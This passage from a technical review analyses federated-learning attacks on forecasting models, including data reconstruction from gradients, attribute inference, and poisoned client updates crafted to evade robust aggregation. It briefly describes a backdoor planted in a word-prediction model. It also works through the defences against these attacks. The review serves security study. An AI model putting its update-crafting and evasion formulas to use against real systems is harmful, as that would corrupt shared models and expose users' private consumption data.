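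In a network with many layers, the attacker usually replaces the division with a search called gradient inversion. It guesses a record $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$, feeds it to its copy of the model and computes the gradient that this guess would produce. It measures the distance $D$ between that gradient and the observed one, $g$, shifts the guess in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats this thousands of times:

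$$\min_{\tilde x,\tilde y}\ D\big(\nabla \ell(w;\tilde x,\tilde y),\,g\big)+R(\tilde x,\tilde y)$$

The term $R$ penalises guesses that do not look like real data. The search resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the data changes. It requires a copy of the model, which is why Wei and colleagues connect model leakage with data leakage.

Most early attacks were against classifiers. A classifier's target is one of a few categories, and the attacker can often read it directly from the gradient, whereas a forecast's target can be any number.

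### Reconstructing load curves with TS-Inverse

*TS-Inverse* (2025) adapts gradient inversion to time series. Its attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees the gradient of one batch. The experiments cover four forecasting networks: fully connected (FCN), convolutional (CNN), temporal convolutional (TCN, which combines past values spaced increasingly far apart) and gated recurrent (GRU, which processes the series step by step and updates a running summary).

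Three of the four datasets contain electricity consumption data. Electricity 370 and London Smartmeter are public, and the third is proprietary. The model uses one day of this data to forecast the next, in steps of 15 or 30 minutes. The fourth dataset, KDDCup 2018, contains hourly air quality data, and the model uses five days of it to forecast the next two.

The attack compares gradients by the sum of absolute differences. Some earlier attacks compared only the gradients' direction, which discards their size, and in forecasting the size carries information about the target. TS-Inverse then adds three penalties:

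- **Quantile predictions.** Before the attack, the server trains a second network on auxiliary data to turn a gradient into likely ranges for the values behind it. It predicts the levels below which 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of values should fall. A guess outside these ranges incurs a penalty.
- **Periodicity.** For a series $s$ of length $T$ and a cycle of $p$ steps, the penalty is $\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_t |s_t-s_{t+p}|$. It draws each value towards the value one cycle later, for example 18:00 on Monday towards 18:00 on Tuesday.
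- **Trend.** The attack fits a straight line through the guess and penalises the distance from it.

Total variation, a smoothing penalty common in attacks on images, made the attack less accurate here. On the Electricity data, applying it to the target reduced the target's error from 0.094 to 0.009 but raised the input's error from 0.002 to 0.797.

These errors are symmetric mean absolute percentage errors (sMAPE). The measure divides each gap between the true and reconstructed values by their average size, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If the true value is 100, a reconstruction of 110 gives an error of about 0.1, and a reconstruction of 60 gives 0.5.

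With one record per batch, even the earlier attacks reconstructed the FCN's data almost perfectly. For the CNN and TCN, the table compares the best earlier result with the better of two TS-Inverse variants.

| Network and data | Input: best earlier | Input: TS-Inverse | Target: best earlier | Target: TS-Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Electricity 370 | 0.002 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
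| CNN, London | 0.027 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| CNN, proprietary | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| CNN, KDDCup | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.029 | below 0.001 |
| TCN, Electricity 370 | 0.158 | 0.089 | 0.362 | below 0.001 |
| TCN, London | 0.743 | 0.188 | 1.079 | below 0.001 |
| TCN, proprietary | 0.530 | 0.172 | 1.028 | below 0.001 |
| TCN, KDDCup | 0.728 | 0.509 | 1.072 | below 0.001 |

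The "best earlier" figures make the older attacks look better than any single one was, because different attacks did best on inputs and on targets. For example, on the CNN and the London data, the attack with an input error of 0.027 had a target error of 1.136. TS-Inverse recovered both inputs and targets. Its near-zero target errors come from a variant that solves for the target directly, applying the division from the two-number example to the network's last layer.

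*TS-Inverse* claims a two- to tenfold improvement over earlier methods, but its table shows an improvement of about 1.4 to 4 times for the TCN's inputs. The improvement for targets is much larger, but the direct solution works only with a batch size of one.

Larger batches made the attack much less accurate. Without the three penalties, the TCN's input error on the Electricity data rose from 0.081 with one record per batch to 0.554 with four. In separate runs with four records, the penalties together reduced the error from 0.515 to 0.124. On the London data, the periodicity penalty lowered the error at only one of the four strengths tried, from 0.603 to 0.467, and raised it at the other three.

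An attacker would have to choose those strengths without knowing the true data. The experiments also give the attacker favourable auxiliary data, taken from the validation part of the same datasets. A utility that runs the server might have old readings from its own customers, but an outsider would probably have to use readings from elsewhere. Batches of four are also small compared with the batches of 16 to 800 that Gupta and Torra (2025) use to train their forecasting models in *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Time-Series Forecasting*.

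The GRU was the hardest to invert, because many different inputs can lead to the same running summary. The attack could still recover the targets when a fully connected layer produced the forecast, but it recovered only the trend when a second GRU did. Zheng and Li's traffic model is also recurrent, so this attack might reveal less about a base station than about a household whose forecasts come from a CNN.

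### Inferring one attribute from a regression model

An observer who already knows most of a record may want to infer the rest. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024), the attacker knows the target and every input except one. In the paper's introductory experiment, four clients trained a network on US income data, and the attacker tried to infer the gender in each record.

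Earlier attacks tried both values and kept the one whose gradient best matched the client's update. They were right 71% of the time in a classification task. In regression, their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, once the client had more than 256 records. Diana and colleagues attribute this drop to the choice of attack, so it doesn't show that forecasting is safe. An attacker that has a model fitted to that client's data alone can do up to 30 percentage points better by keeping the value that makes the model's prediction more accurate.

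For linear regression with a squared loss, they prove a lower bound on the success of this method:

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{4E_c}{\theta_s^2}$$

Here $E_c$ is the model's mean squared error on client $c$'s data, and $\theta_s$ is the parameter that multiplies the secret attribute, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose a housing company's records cover many homes, and the attribute is whether a home has an electric car, which adds $\theta_s = 2$ kW to the forecast of evening demand. If the model's RMSE is 0.5 kW, $E_c$ is 0.25 and the attacker gets the attribute right for at least 75% of the homes. The minimum is 96% with an RMSE of 0.2 kW and zero with an RMSE of 1 kW.

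The attacker picks the wrong value only when the model's prediction for that record is off by at least half the attribute's effect, here 1 kW. Each such error adds at least $\theta_s^2/4$ to the sum of squared errors, so a model with a small MSE cannot have many of them.

The global model fits a client's data less closely than the client's own optimum, so the attacker first reconstructs that local optimum. In linear regression, an observer can do this using a series of exchanges. An honest client in the one-parameter example sends an update of +0.1 when it starts from 0.8 and +0.05 when it starts from 0.9. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 1, so 1 is the client's local optimum. With $d$ parameters, the observer needs more than $d$ exchanges. The result is exact when the client uses all its data in each step and approximate when it trains on random batches. For models other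 than linear regression, Diana and colleagues rely on an active attacker that also tampers with the models the client receives.

### A server that doctors the model

Gradient inversion leaves the attacker unsure whether it has succeeded. An attacker can tell a reconstructed photograph from noise by looking at it, but a wrong load curve can look as plausible as the right one. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack in which a malicious server certifies that its reconstructions are correct.

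The attack works on a first layer of neurons that output zero unless a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. Only records above the threshold contribute to a neuron's gradient. The server gives two neurons the same weights but slightly different thresholds, so records that fall between the thresholds activate only one of them. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's isolates the contribution of those records. If there is exactly one such record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers its inputs, as in the one-record example.

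An earlier version of the attack kept halving the gap between thresholds until it fell below a preset width, with no test for whether one record or several remained inside. The new version adds an algebraic test that detects when a gap contains a single record, and stops searching there. In a two-dimensional illustration, it needed four rounds instead of six. After isolating a record, it also recovers the record's target. Diana and colleagues believe it is the first attack to provably recover continuous targets in regression. TS-Inverse already had an exact formula for a batch of one, but the new attack works on large batches.

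The server needs only the possible range of each input and no auxiliary data. But the attack assumes that clients take a single step on all their data each round and that they train on the model they receive without checking it. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) disputes the second assumption. It argues that attacks by malicious servers are "inherently limited in practice" and that clients can often detect them with basic monitoring. It also proposes a lightweight check for clients to run before local training. The paper came out a year before the certified attack, so it does not show whether the check would catch that attack. However, a first layer full of neurons with identical weights would be conspicuous to a client that inspected the model.

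### Training settings that make reconstruction harder

Under federated averaging, an observer sees even less than these attacks assume. According to *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), the observer has each client's starting parameters, final parameters and number of examples. With $N$ examples, batches of size $B$ and $E$ epochs, the client takes $E\lceil N/B\rceil$ steps between the starting and final parameters. A year of hourly data gives roughly 8,760 examples, so ten epochs with batches of 32 take 2,740 steps. If the client took only one step, the observer could divide the update by the learning rate to get the gradient.

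Wei and colleagues found that reconstructed images got worse as the number of local steps rose from one to nine. They also found that early rounds reveal more than late ones, because gradients shrink as the model improves. A system that trains for only three rounds, like that of Sievers and colleagues, may never reach the safer late rounds.

These settings do not protect against every attack. Long local training hides individual gradients, but it also brings the uploaded parameters close to the client's local optimum, which is what an attribute-inference attacker wants. In the one-parameter example, ten local steps would take the client from 0.8 to 0.9998. Using all the data in each step prevents the simple division, but it also allows an observer to reconstruct a linear client's optimum exactly, and the certified attack assumes it.

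### Secure aggregation

*Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that secure aggregation can give the server a weighted average of the updates as well as their plain sum. Pairs of clients can hide their individual updates by agreeing on random masks that cancel out. Suppose two clients want to send +0.05 and +0.15. They agree on the number 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 7.05 and −6.85 and learns only that the sum is 0.2. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and must handle clients that drop out.

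The masks used in secure aggregation cancel, so the global model is the same as without them. Wei and colleagues report a minimal effect on accuracy and identify communication as the main overhead. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of poisoning.

The protection from secure aggregation depends on how many honest clients' updates are summed together. In a group of two, the server cannot separate the updates, but either client can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. A server that secretly runs one of the two clients can do the same. A blog post in Communications of the ACM warns of attacks that let the server separate clients' contributions even after secure aggregation. It also says that most earlier work relied on very small batches or unrealistic changes to the model's architecture.

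### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result, whatever else they know. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the outcome is almost equally likely with or without the record. To achieve this, the training program shrinks any gradient or update longer than a fixed bound and adds random noise proportional to that bound.

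In forecasting, the strength of the protection depends on what counts as one record. If the inputs are three recent values and one value from each of two earlier cycles, each hour's reading appears in six training examples, once as a target and five times as an input. Protecting single examples therefore protects a single hour less well, and a habit that repeats every evening even less. To protect a whole household, the guarantee must hold for datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client.

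*From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) points out that noise added by the server gives no protection against the server itself, whereas a client can add noise before it uploads. Client-side noise reduces accuracy more when there are few clients to average it out. If each of the ten clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its update, the expected MSE after the round rises from 0.01 to 0.011. With two clients, it rises to 0.015.

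Wei and colleagues measured how much added noise degrades image recognition, comparing a fixed amount of noise with an amount that declines over the rounds as the gradients shrink.

| Accuracy on | No noise | Fixed noise | Declining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Clothing | 86.1% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Objects | 67.4% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Faces | 69.5% | 64.9% | 68.3% |

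Both kinds of noise prevented reconstruction by the paper's criterion. In a separate test on faces, a larger amount of plain random noise cut accuracy from 69.5% to 34.4%. None of these figures can be converted into a forecasting error.

For load forecasting, *TS-Inverse* shows that how well a defense appears to work depends on the attack used to test it. On the FCN and the Electricity data, random noise raised the input error of TS-Inverse from nearly zero to 0.593. Under the same noise, an older attack that trains a network to turn gradients into data had an error of only 0.222, probably because its training had included noisy gradients. Testing only TS-Inverse would therefore have overestimated the protection from noise. Pruning the gradients (dropping some of their entries) barely helped against either attack.

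Gupta and Torra tested another protection on consumption data from 370 Portuguese households. Each client sorts its time series into groups of at least $k$ similar ones and trains on the group averages, so that no single series stands out. On the electricity data, their best centralised model had an MAE of 0.0012, while the same type of network had 0.1017 in the protected federated version with $k=12$, about 85 times as much. Gupta and Torra nevertheless call the results comparable to centralised training.

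The grouping may not have caused the federated models' higher error. The federated models trained for three rounds and the centralised ones for 40, there was no federated run without grouping, and for this network larger groups lowered the error. Gupta and Torra did not run an attack, so the experiment does not show how much privacy the grouping added. The method also needs clients with several series each, so a household with one meter could not use it.

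Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy hides the global model from a participating client. Secure aggregation conceals the updates on their way to the server, but the server still broadcasts the result. Differential privacy can obscure what a client learns by subtracting successive models, but the client still receives the noisy model that everybody uses to forecast, which is the one a poisoner needs to know. Hiding that model would require the client's device to train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the device's owner cannot read. Wei and colleagues consider this a substantial burden for small devices, and Diana and colleagues call a reliable version for federated learning an open challenge.

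## How a poisoned update is built

A malicious client can send any update, but needs one that will still have the intended effect after the server combines it with the other clients' updates. When the server takes a plain or weighted average, the attacker can solve the averaging formula for that update.

### Solving the average for one update

Suppose that client $m$, whose weight in the average is $a_m$, wants the next global model to be $w^*$. The server will compute

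$$w_{t+1}=w_t+a_m\tilde\Delta_m+\sum_{k\neq m}a_k\Delta_k$$

Putting $w^*$ on the left and solving for the false update gives

$$\tilde\Delta_m=\frac{1}{a_m}\Big(w^*-w_t-\sum_{k\neq m}a_k\Delta_k\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the change the attacker wants minus the change the honest clients will cause anyway. Dividing by $a_m$ offsets the averaging, which will shrink the update by that factor.

In the ten-client example, $w$ is 0.8, each weight is one tenth, and the nine honest clients together move $w$ by 0.09. An attacker who wants $w=0$ sends $10\times(0-0.8-0.09)=-8.9$. The server computes

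$$w=0.8+\frac{9\times0.1-8.9}{10}=0$$

The model now forecasts 0 instead of 1, so its MSE is 1, compared with 0.01 after an honest round. To reach $w=-100$, the attacker sends −1008.9, and the MSE becomes $(-100-1)^2=10{,}201$.

The same method works for any number of parameters, because the server averages each one separately. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one participant can make any linear combination of updates equal any vector it chooses, as long as its own weight is not zero. To set that weight to zero, the server would have to know which client is malicious.

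The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the other clients will send. Bhagoji and colleagues drop this assumption. Their attacker ignores the honest updates and multiplies the change it wants by $1/a_m$. In the example, it would send −8 and bring $w$ to 0.09, missing its target by exactly the honest clients' contribution. Because that contribution shrinks as training converges, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) leaves the honest updates out of the attacker's formula.

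An attacker can also estimate the other clients' updates by training honestly first and assuming that theirs will be similar. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes such an estimate for an attacker who knows only the data and models of the clients it controls. The non-IID version of the example, with local optima at 0.9 and 1.1, shows how useful this knowledge is. If the attacker is one of the clients at 0.9, the other nine will together move $w$ by 0.095.

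| What the attacker assumes the others send | Its update | Resulting $w$ (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8.00 | 0.095 |
| The +0.05 it would have sent honestly | −8.45 | 0.05 |
| Their true updates | −8.95 | 0 |

If the attacker knows every honest update, its aim improves by less than 0.1. An attacker who only wants a large error does better by doubling its first guess to −16, which moves $w$ to about −0.7.

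The attacker also needs to know how much weight the server gives its update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) attacks a system in which the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate and $n$ is the total number of participants. The attacker therefore has to scale its update by $n/\eta$. Clients usually know neither number, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can estimate the ratio by experiment.

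If the server weights clients by the number of examples they report, the attacker can increase its weight by overstating its count. For example, if the nine honest clients have 100 examples each and the attacker claims 900, its weight rises to one half, and an update of −1.7 is enough to bring $w$ to 0. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) calls such weighting unsafe without further precautions and uses only unweighted averages.

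Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the scaled attack "model replacement". They used it to plant a backdoor that makes a word-prediction model complete certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. With 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to make the backdoor work half the time, whereas an attack that only corrupted training data needed 400 attackers.

### Why a forecasting error has no ceiling

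If the attacker in the ten-client example sends an update $s$, the new parameter is $0.89+s/10$ and the error is

$$\text{MSE}=\Big(\frac{s}{10}-0.11\Big)^2$$

Once $s$ is large, an update ten times as large produces an MSE about a hundred times as large. Blanchard and colleagues' result implies that one client can set $w$ to any value, and the squared error grows without limit as $w$ moves away from 1.

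Suppose instead that a classifier with the same parameter labels an hour "busy" when $w\times x$ exceeds 0.5, and that every hour really is busy. Any update below −3.9 pushes $w$ under 0.5 and makes every label wrong. Accuracy is then zero whether the attacker sends −8.9 or −1008.9.

Untargeted attacks usually leave a classifier's accuracy well above zero, because even a ruined classifier guesses right some of the time. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. In *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), adding ten fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones reduced models trained with plain averaging to random guessing on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and shopping records.

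Some forecasting models limit how large the error can get. If a network's last step is a weighted sum, an attacker can enlarge the forecasts without limit by enlarging the weights. But some networks restrict their output to a fixed range, and a mobile operator could limit forecasts to between zero and a base station's capacity. If the operator in the example limited forecasts to between 0 and 2, the MSE could not exceed 1. Without such a limit, the damage measured under plain averaging depends mostly on the scaling factor the researchers chose for the attacker, so an MSE of 10,201 instead of 1 does not mean the ten-client system is ten thousand times as vulnerable.

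Honest training also repairs some of the damage. After the attacker has forced $w$ to −100, each fully honest round halves the distance to 1, and after ten rounds the MSE is back below 0.01. A neural network may not recover as smoothly. An attacker who wants lasting damage has to repeat the attack or attack late in training. Cao and Gong point out that even one compromised client can do substantial harm if the server selects it near the end. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that many federated models continue to learn after deployment, so a malicious client will get more chances to attack.

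### What each attack has to observe

Published attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must see to compute its update. In the table, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive scaling factors, $z$ is a vector of random numbers, $w'$ is a model that performs badly, $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of the honest updates, and $p$ is a harmful direction.

| Attack | False update | What the attacker must observe |
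|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | $\lambda z$ | Nothing, if it knows the number of parameters |
| Sign flipping | $-\lambda\Delta_m$ | The global model, to train on its own data |
| Model replacement | $(w^*-w_t)/a_m$ | The global model and its own weight |
| History attack | $-\lambda(w_t-w_{t-1})$ | Two successive global models |
| MPAF | $\lambda(w'-w_t)$ | The global model |
| Inner product manipulation | $-\lambda\bar\Delta$ | The honest updates |
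| Optimised attacks | $\bar\Delta+\gamma p$ | The honest updates or an estimate of them, and in some versions the aggregation rule |

### Attacks open to any participant

An attacker who sends a random update aims only to disrupt training, and the attack works because almost any large displacement makes a trained model worse. If the attacker in the ten-client example draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution, the expected MSE after the round is $0.0121+\lambda^2/100$. With $\lambda=10$, that is about 1, the same as with the calculated update of −8.9. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that the noise is especially disruptive late in training, when the honest updates vary less.

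Several attackers do more damage if they agree on one random vector. Two attackers add $4\lambda^2/100$ to the expected MSE if they send the same vector, but only $2\lambda^2/100$ if they draw independently, because their vectors partly cancel. To coordinate, they need to communicate, but they still don't need to see the global model.

A client that flips signs trains as prescribed, then reverses the resulting update and enlarges it. Training on the client's own data produces an update that would improve the model, so the reversed update should make it worse.

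Cao and Gong designed their attack for fake clients, which have no data to train on. They assume that the attacker sees only the global models it receives and does not know the aggregation rule, the server's learning rate or any honest update. They first consider the history attack, which reverses the last change in the global model and scales it up. The idea is that successive honest changes are similar, especially near convergence, so the reverse of the last one should undo the next.

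The history attack soon starts reversing changes that it caused itself. Suppose an honest round has taken $w$ from 0.8 to 0.9, and one of the ten clients then attacks with $\lambda=100$. It sends −10, which brings $w$ down to −0.055. Because the last change is now a fall, the client sends +95.5 in the next round and $w$ rises to about 10. The round after that takes $w$ to about −94. These swings ruin the model under plain averaging. But if the server limits how far one client can move the model, pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel. Cao and Gong suspect that this is why the history attack did little against such servers.

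MPAF, short for "Model Poisoning Attack based on Fake clients", pushes the global model toward the same base model $w'$ in every round. The attacker picks a $w'$ with low accuracy, such as one with random parameters, then subtracts the current global model from it and sends the result multiplied by $\lambda$. If $w'=0$ and $\lambda=10$, the attacker in the ten-client example always sends a negative update, and $w$ settles at about 0.31 instead of 1.

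Cao and Gong tested MPAF, the random attack, and the history attack against a server that removes the extreme values of each parameter before averaging. With 100 fake clients and 1,000 genuine ones, MPAF lowered accuracy on the shopping records by 32%, while the other two lowered it by at most 4%. Against plain averaging, all three attacks reduced the classifier to guessing, so the choice of attack matters only if the server has a defense.

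Zhang, Fang and colleagues describe MPAF as multiplying the last global update by a negative factor, but that is the history attack. They also object that a server could easily spot MPAF's updates because it enlarges them by a factor such as a million. With that factor, a single fake client in the ten-client example would take $w$ from 0.8 to about −80,000, far past the base model it was supposed to imitate. Cao and Gong used a million by default, but they found that the damage levels off as the factor grows, so an attacker could use a much smaller one. Like MPAF, Zhang, Fang and colleagues' own fake traffic injection pulls the global model towards a bad one.

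None of these attacks needs model leakage beyond what ordinary participation provides. Leakage can still help a client that the server selects only occasionally, because the history attack requires the previous global model. Such a client may not have that model but could capture it from an unencrypted broadcast. For MPAF, the model that the server sends with the invitation to train is enough.

MPAF is also relevant to the dispute over how many attackers are realistic. Cao and Gong argue that "Back to the Drawing Board" considered only compromised devices, whereas an attacker can run many fake phones on one computer with free software. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this for systems built on third-party software but not for services such as Gboard, which have protections against fake clients. In forecasting, the realistic number of attackers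 would depend on how clients register. It is harder to add fake clients to a utility's system if each client is tied to an installed meter than if the utility accepts any device with an app.

### Attacks that use other clients' updates

The remaining attacks assume a server that does more than average the clients' updates. Some servers use a robust aggregation rule, which tries to limit the effect of outlying updates, so the attacker has to stay within the range that the rule tolerates. The attacker can find that range only if it knows roughly what the honest clients are sending.

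Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, observe that training depends on the direction of the combined update, while many robust rules guarantee only that the result lies close to the honest mean. In the one-parameter model, a result within 0.15 of the honest +0.1 could be −0.05, which points the wrong way. Their attacker therefore sends a scaled negative of the honest mean to reverse the combined update. The attack is called "inner product manipulation" because the inner product shows whether two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Against plain averaging in the ten-client example, the attacker needs to send only −0.9 to stop the model from learning, and a slightly more negative value sends it backwards.

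Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turn the same aim into an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for updates that push the aggregate as far as possible in the direction opposite to the one it would take without an attack. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker first estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter. It then moves every parameter the other way and searches for the step size, running the server's aggregation rule on its own computer to check that the false update would get through. If it does not know the rule, it assumes one. It can estimate the directions from the models that the clients it controls would have sent honestly, so it may not need to read other clients' models.

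Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a more general method in 2021, which Mozaffari and colleagues call DYN-OPT. The attacker averages the honest updates it can see, picks a harmful direction $p$, and finds the largest step $\gamma$ along it that the server's aggregation rule will still accept. Starting from the honest mean makes the false update look ordinary. Plain averaging accepts any update, so against it DYN-OPT takes a random direction and a very large step. Knowing the honest updates therefore helps the attacker only when the server uses a defence.

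In two related attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, Min-Max and Min-Sum, the attacker needs to know how much honest updates differ, but not the server's aggregation rule. Min-Max keeps the false update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-Sum similarly limits the sum of its squared distances from the honest updates. These limits make the false update hard to detect for a server that judges updates by distance.

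These attackers need the honest updates for the current round before they send their own. Subtracting successive global models reveals the other clients' combined update only after the round has ended, which is too late. The attacker therefore has to intercept unencrypted uploads or get help from someone with access to the server. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from the attacker, but it would not stop the random attack or MPAF.

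Attackers who cannot intercept anything can work from other information. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attacker that compromises a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data and produces synthetic examples for a large number of fake clients. It can then estimate the honest updates. They tested it on handwritten characters and small photographs. Wei, Li and colleagues describe a "blind" version for an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule. The attacker observes how the global model changed after the last false update and adjusts the next one. Their tests include a house-price dataset, a rare regression task in this literature.

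### Staying close to honest updates

Some attackers train their update to avoid detection as well as to achieve the attack's goal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues have the attacker minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the attack's goal and one for how unusual the model would look to the server. Bhagoji and colleagues alternate between the two goals. Their simple scaled attack was detectable in every round, both by its poor accuracy on test data and its distance from other updates, while the alternating version avoided detection in almost all rounds. "A Little Is Enough", which Zhang, Liu and colleagues include in their survey, makes a small change to every parameter, well within the normal variation between honest clients.

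In the one-parameter model, an attacker who stays close to the honest updates can do almost no harm. If those updates lie between +0.05 and +0.15, Min-Max confines the attacker to the same range. The attacker has much more room in larger models. If honest updates vary independently, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, two of them are typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An attacker who starts from their mean can add a deviation of length $\sigma\sqrt d$ in one direction and still be no further from any honest update than honest updates typically are from each other. With 10,000 parameters, this deviation is 100 times the standard deviation of a single parameter.

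To keep this disguise, the attacker must keep its deviation within the range by which honest clients' updates differ, which limits how much it can raise the MSE in one round. An update of −1008.9, for example, looks nothing like an honest one. Non-IID data loosens the limit because honest updates then differ more.

### Steering to a chosen level of error

In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present FedSA, an attack meant to lower the model's performance to a preset level and keep it there. They suggest that a company could use it to make a competitor's product slightly worse without causing an obvious failure.

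The attacker first prepares a reference model $\tilde w$ with the performance it wants, for instance by stopping training early. In each round, it measures the gap $e_t=\tilde w-w_t$ between the reference model and the global model $w_t$. FedSA then uses sliding mode control, an engineering method for keeping a machine on a planned course despite disturbances. The attacker chooses its update so that the gap closes at a speed set by a constant $k$, with an extra correction whenever the global model strays from the planned path. A second constant, $C$, makes the global model settle at $\tilde w+C/k$ instead of $\tilde w$. The attacker can change $C$ during the attack to adjust the damage without preparing a new reference model.

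The attacker computes its update by dividing the intended push by the aggregate's sensitivity to the attacker's model. Under averaging, this sensitivity is $a_m$, so the scaling is the same as in model replacement. If the attacker does not know the aggregation rule, it estimates the sensitivity from how the global model moved after its previous update. The formula also subtracts the honest clients' pull. In Pan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker sees only the global model, so it would have to estimate that pull as well.

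In a simplified version of such an attack on the ten-client example, the attacker wants forecasts to stay 10% too low, which means holding $w$ at 0.9, and wants to halve the remaining gap in each round. If $w$ starts at 0.8, the attacker sends −0.4, −0.425 and −0.4375 in the first three rounds, and its updates approach −0.45. The parameter rises through 0.85 and 0.875 towards 0.9, so training seems to make normal progress but stops early. These updates are about a twentieth the size of −8.9, although in the end each is nine times as large as an honest update and has the opposite sign. A client that trained as prescribed, but whose meter always read zero, would send the same updates.

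Pan and colleagues tested FedSA only on image classification, with 50 clients, 10% of them malicious. On a set of small photographs, plain averaging reached 66.59% accuracy without an attack. FedSA lowered this to 59.76%, close to its preset accuracy of 60%, while four earlier attacks lowered it to between 31.57% and 53.19%. FedSA was less precise against a server that takes the median of each parameter, where accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 69.70% with a preset of 80%.

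Pan and colleagues prove that the gap converges to its intended value if the aggregate responds smoothly to the attacker's model. The median does not meet this condition, because it ignores small changes in any value that is not in the middle. The proof covers the distance between parameters rather than accuracy, so the attacker still has to find out what accuracy each value of $C$ produces.

The method does not require a classifier, so an attacker targeting a forecasting model could choose a reference model with, for example, an RMSE 10% above normal. Pan and colleagues ran no regression experiments, so it is unknown whether FedSA would keep a forecasting model's error at that level.

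## How a server checks updates before combining them

With plain averaging, the server accepts whatever a client sends, and much of the damage described so far depends on that. The server can instead use a rule that discards or shrinks suspicious updates. Since it cannot see the clients' training data, it has to judge each update by comparing it with the other clients' updates, checking it against a fixed limit, or testing it on its own data.

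### Comparing clients with one another

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that clients sent for each parameter and takes the middle one. With an even number of values, the median is the mean of the two in the middle. In the ten-client example, nine clients send +0.1 and the attacker sends −8.9. The two middle values are both +0.1, so $w$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, as in an honest round, and it would rise by the same amount if the attacker sent −1008.9.

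The median protects the model only if attackers are a minority. If five of the ten clients sent −8.9, the middle values would be −8.9 and +0.1, and $w$ would fall to −3.6.

The trimmed mean also sorts the values of each parameter, but it drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Trimming one value from each end removes the −8.9 and one of the honest updates. The remaining eight average +0.1, and $w$ is again 0.9. But if two clients send −8.9, one of them remains after trimming and $w$ falls to −0.225. To be safe, the server must trim at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) object in *FLAegis* that a real server can hardly know that number.

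Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server chooses $f$, the number of attackers it expects among $n$ clients, and gives each update a score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. With ten clients and $f=1$, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the seven nearest updates. An honest update scores 0 and the attacker's scores $7\times9^2=567$, so Krum selects the honest update, +0.1. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

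Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, which allows at most three attackers among ten clients. The server also has to compare every pair of updates, which means 4,950 comparisons with 100 clients.

None of these rules reliably stops an attacker who stays within the honest clients' range, as in the Min-Max attack.

### Limiting size and using trusted data

A server can also limit how far any one client moves the model. Norm clipping shrinks each update that is longer than a limit $M$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

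$$\Delta_k\ \rightarrow\ \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}$$

With $M=0.2$, the attacker's −8.9 becomes −0.2 and $w$ rises to 0.87. If the attacker continues, $w$ settles at about 0.956, so the forecasts remain about 4% too low. Lowering the limit to 0.02 would reduce this error to a tenth, but it would also shrink the honest updates, so $w$ would rise by only 0.016 in the first round. The limit therefore has to suit the size of honest updates, which changes during training.

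A server with trusted data can test each update by adding it to the global model and measuring how well the result forecasts a trusted series. A simple rule then weights each update by the inverse of the resulting model's MSE. In the example, an honest update gives an MSE of 0.01 and gets a weight of 100, while the attacker's gives an MSE of 82.81 and gets a weight of about 0.012. With these weights, $w$ reaches 0.8999. No false update from a single attacker could bring $w$ below about 0.897, because more harmful updates get less weight.

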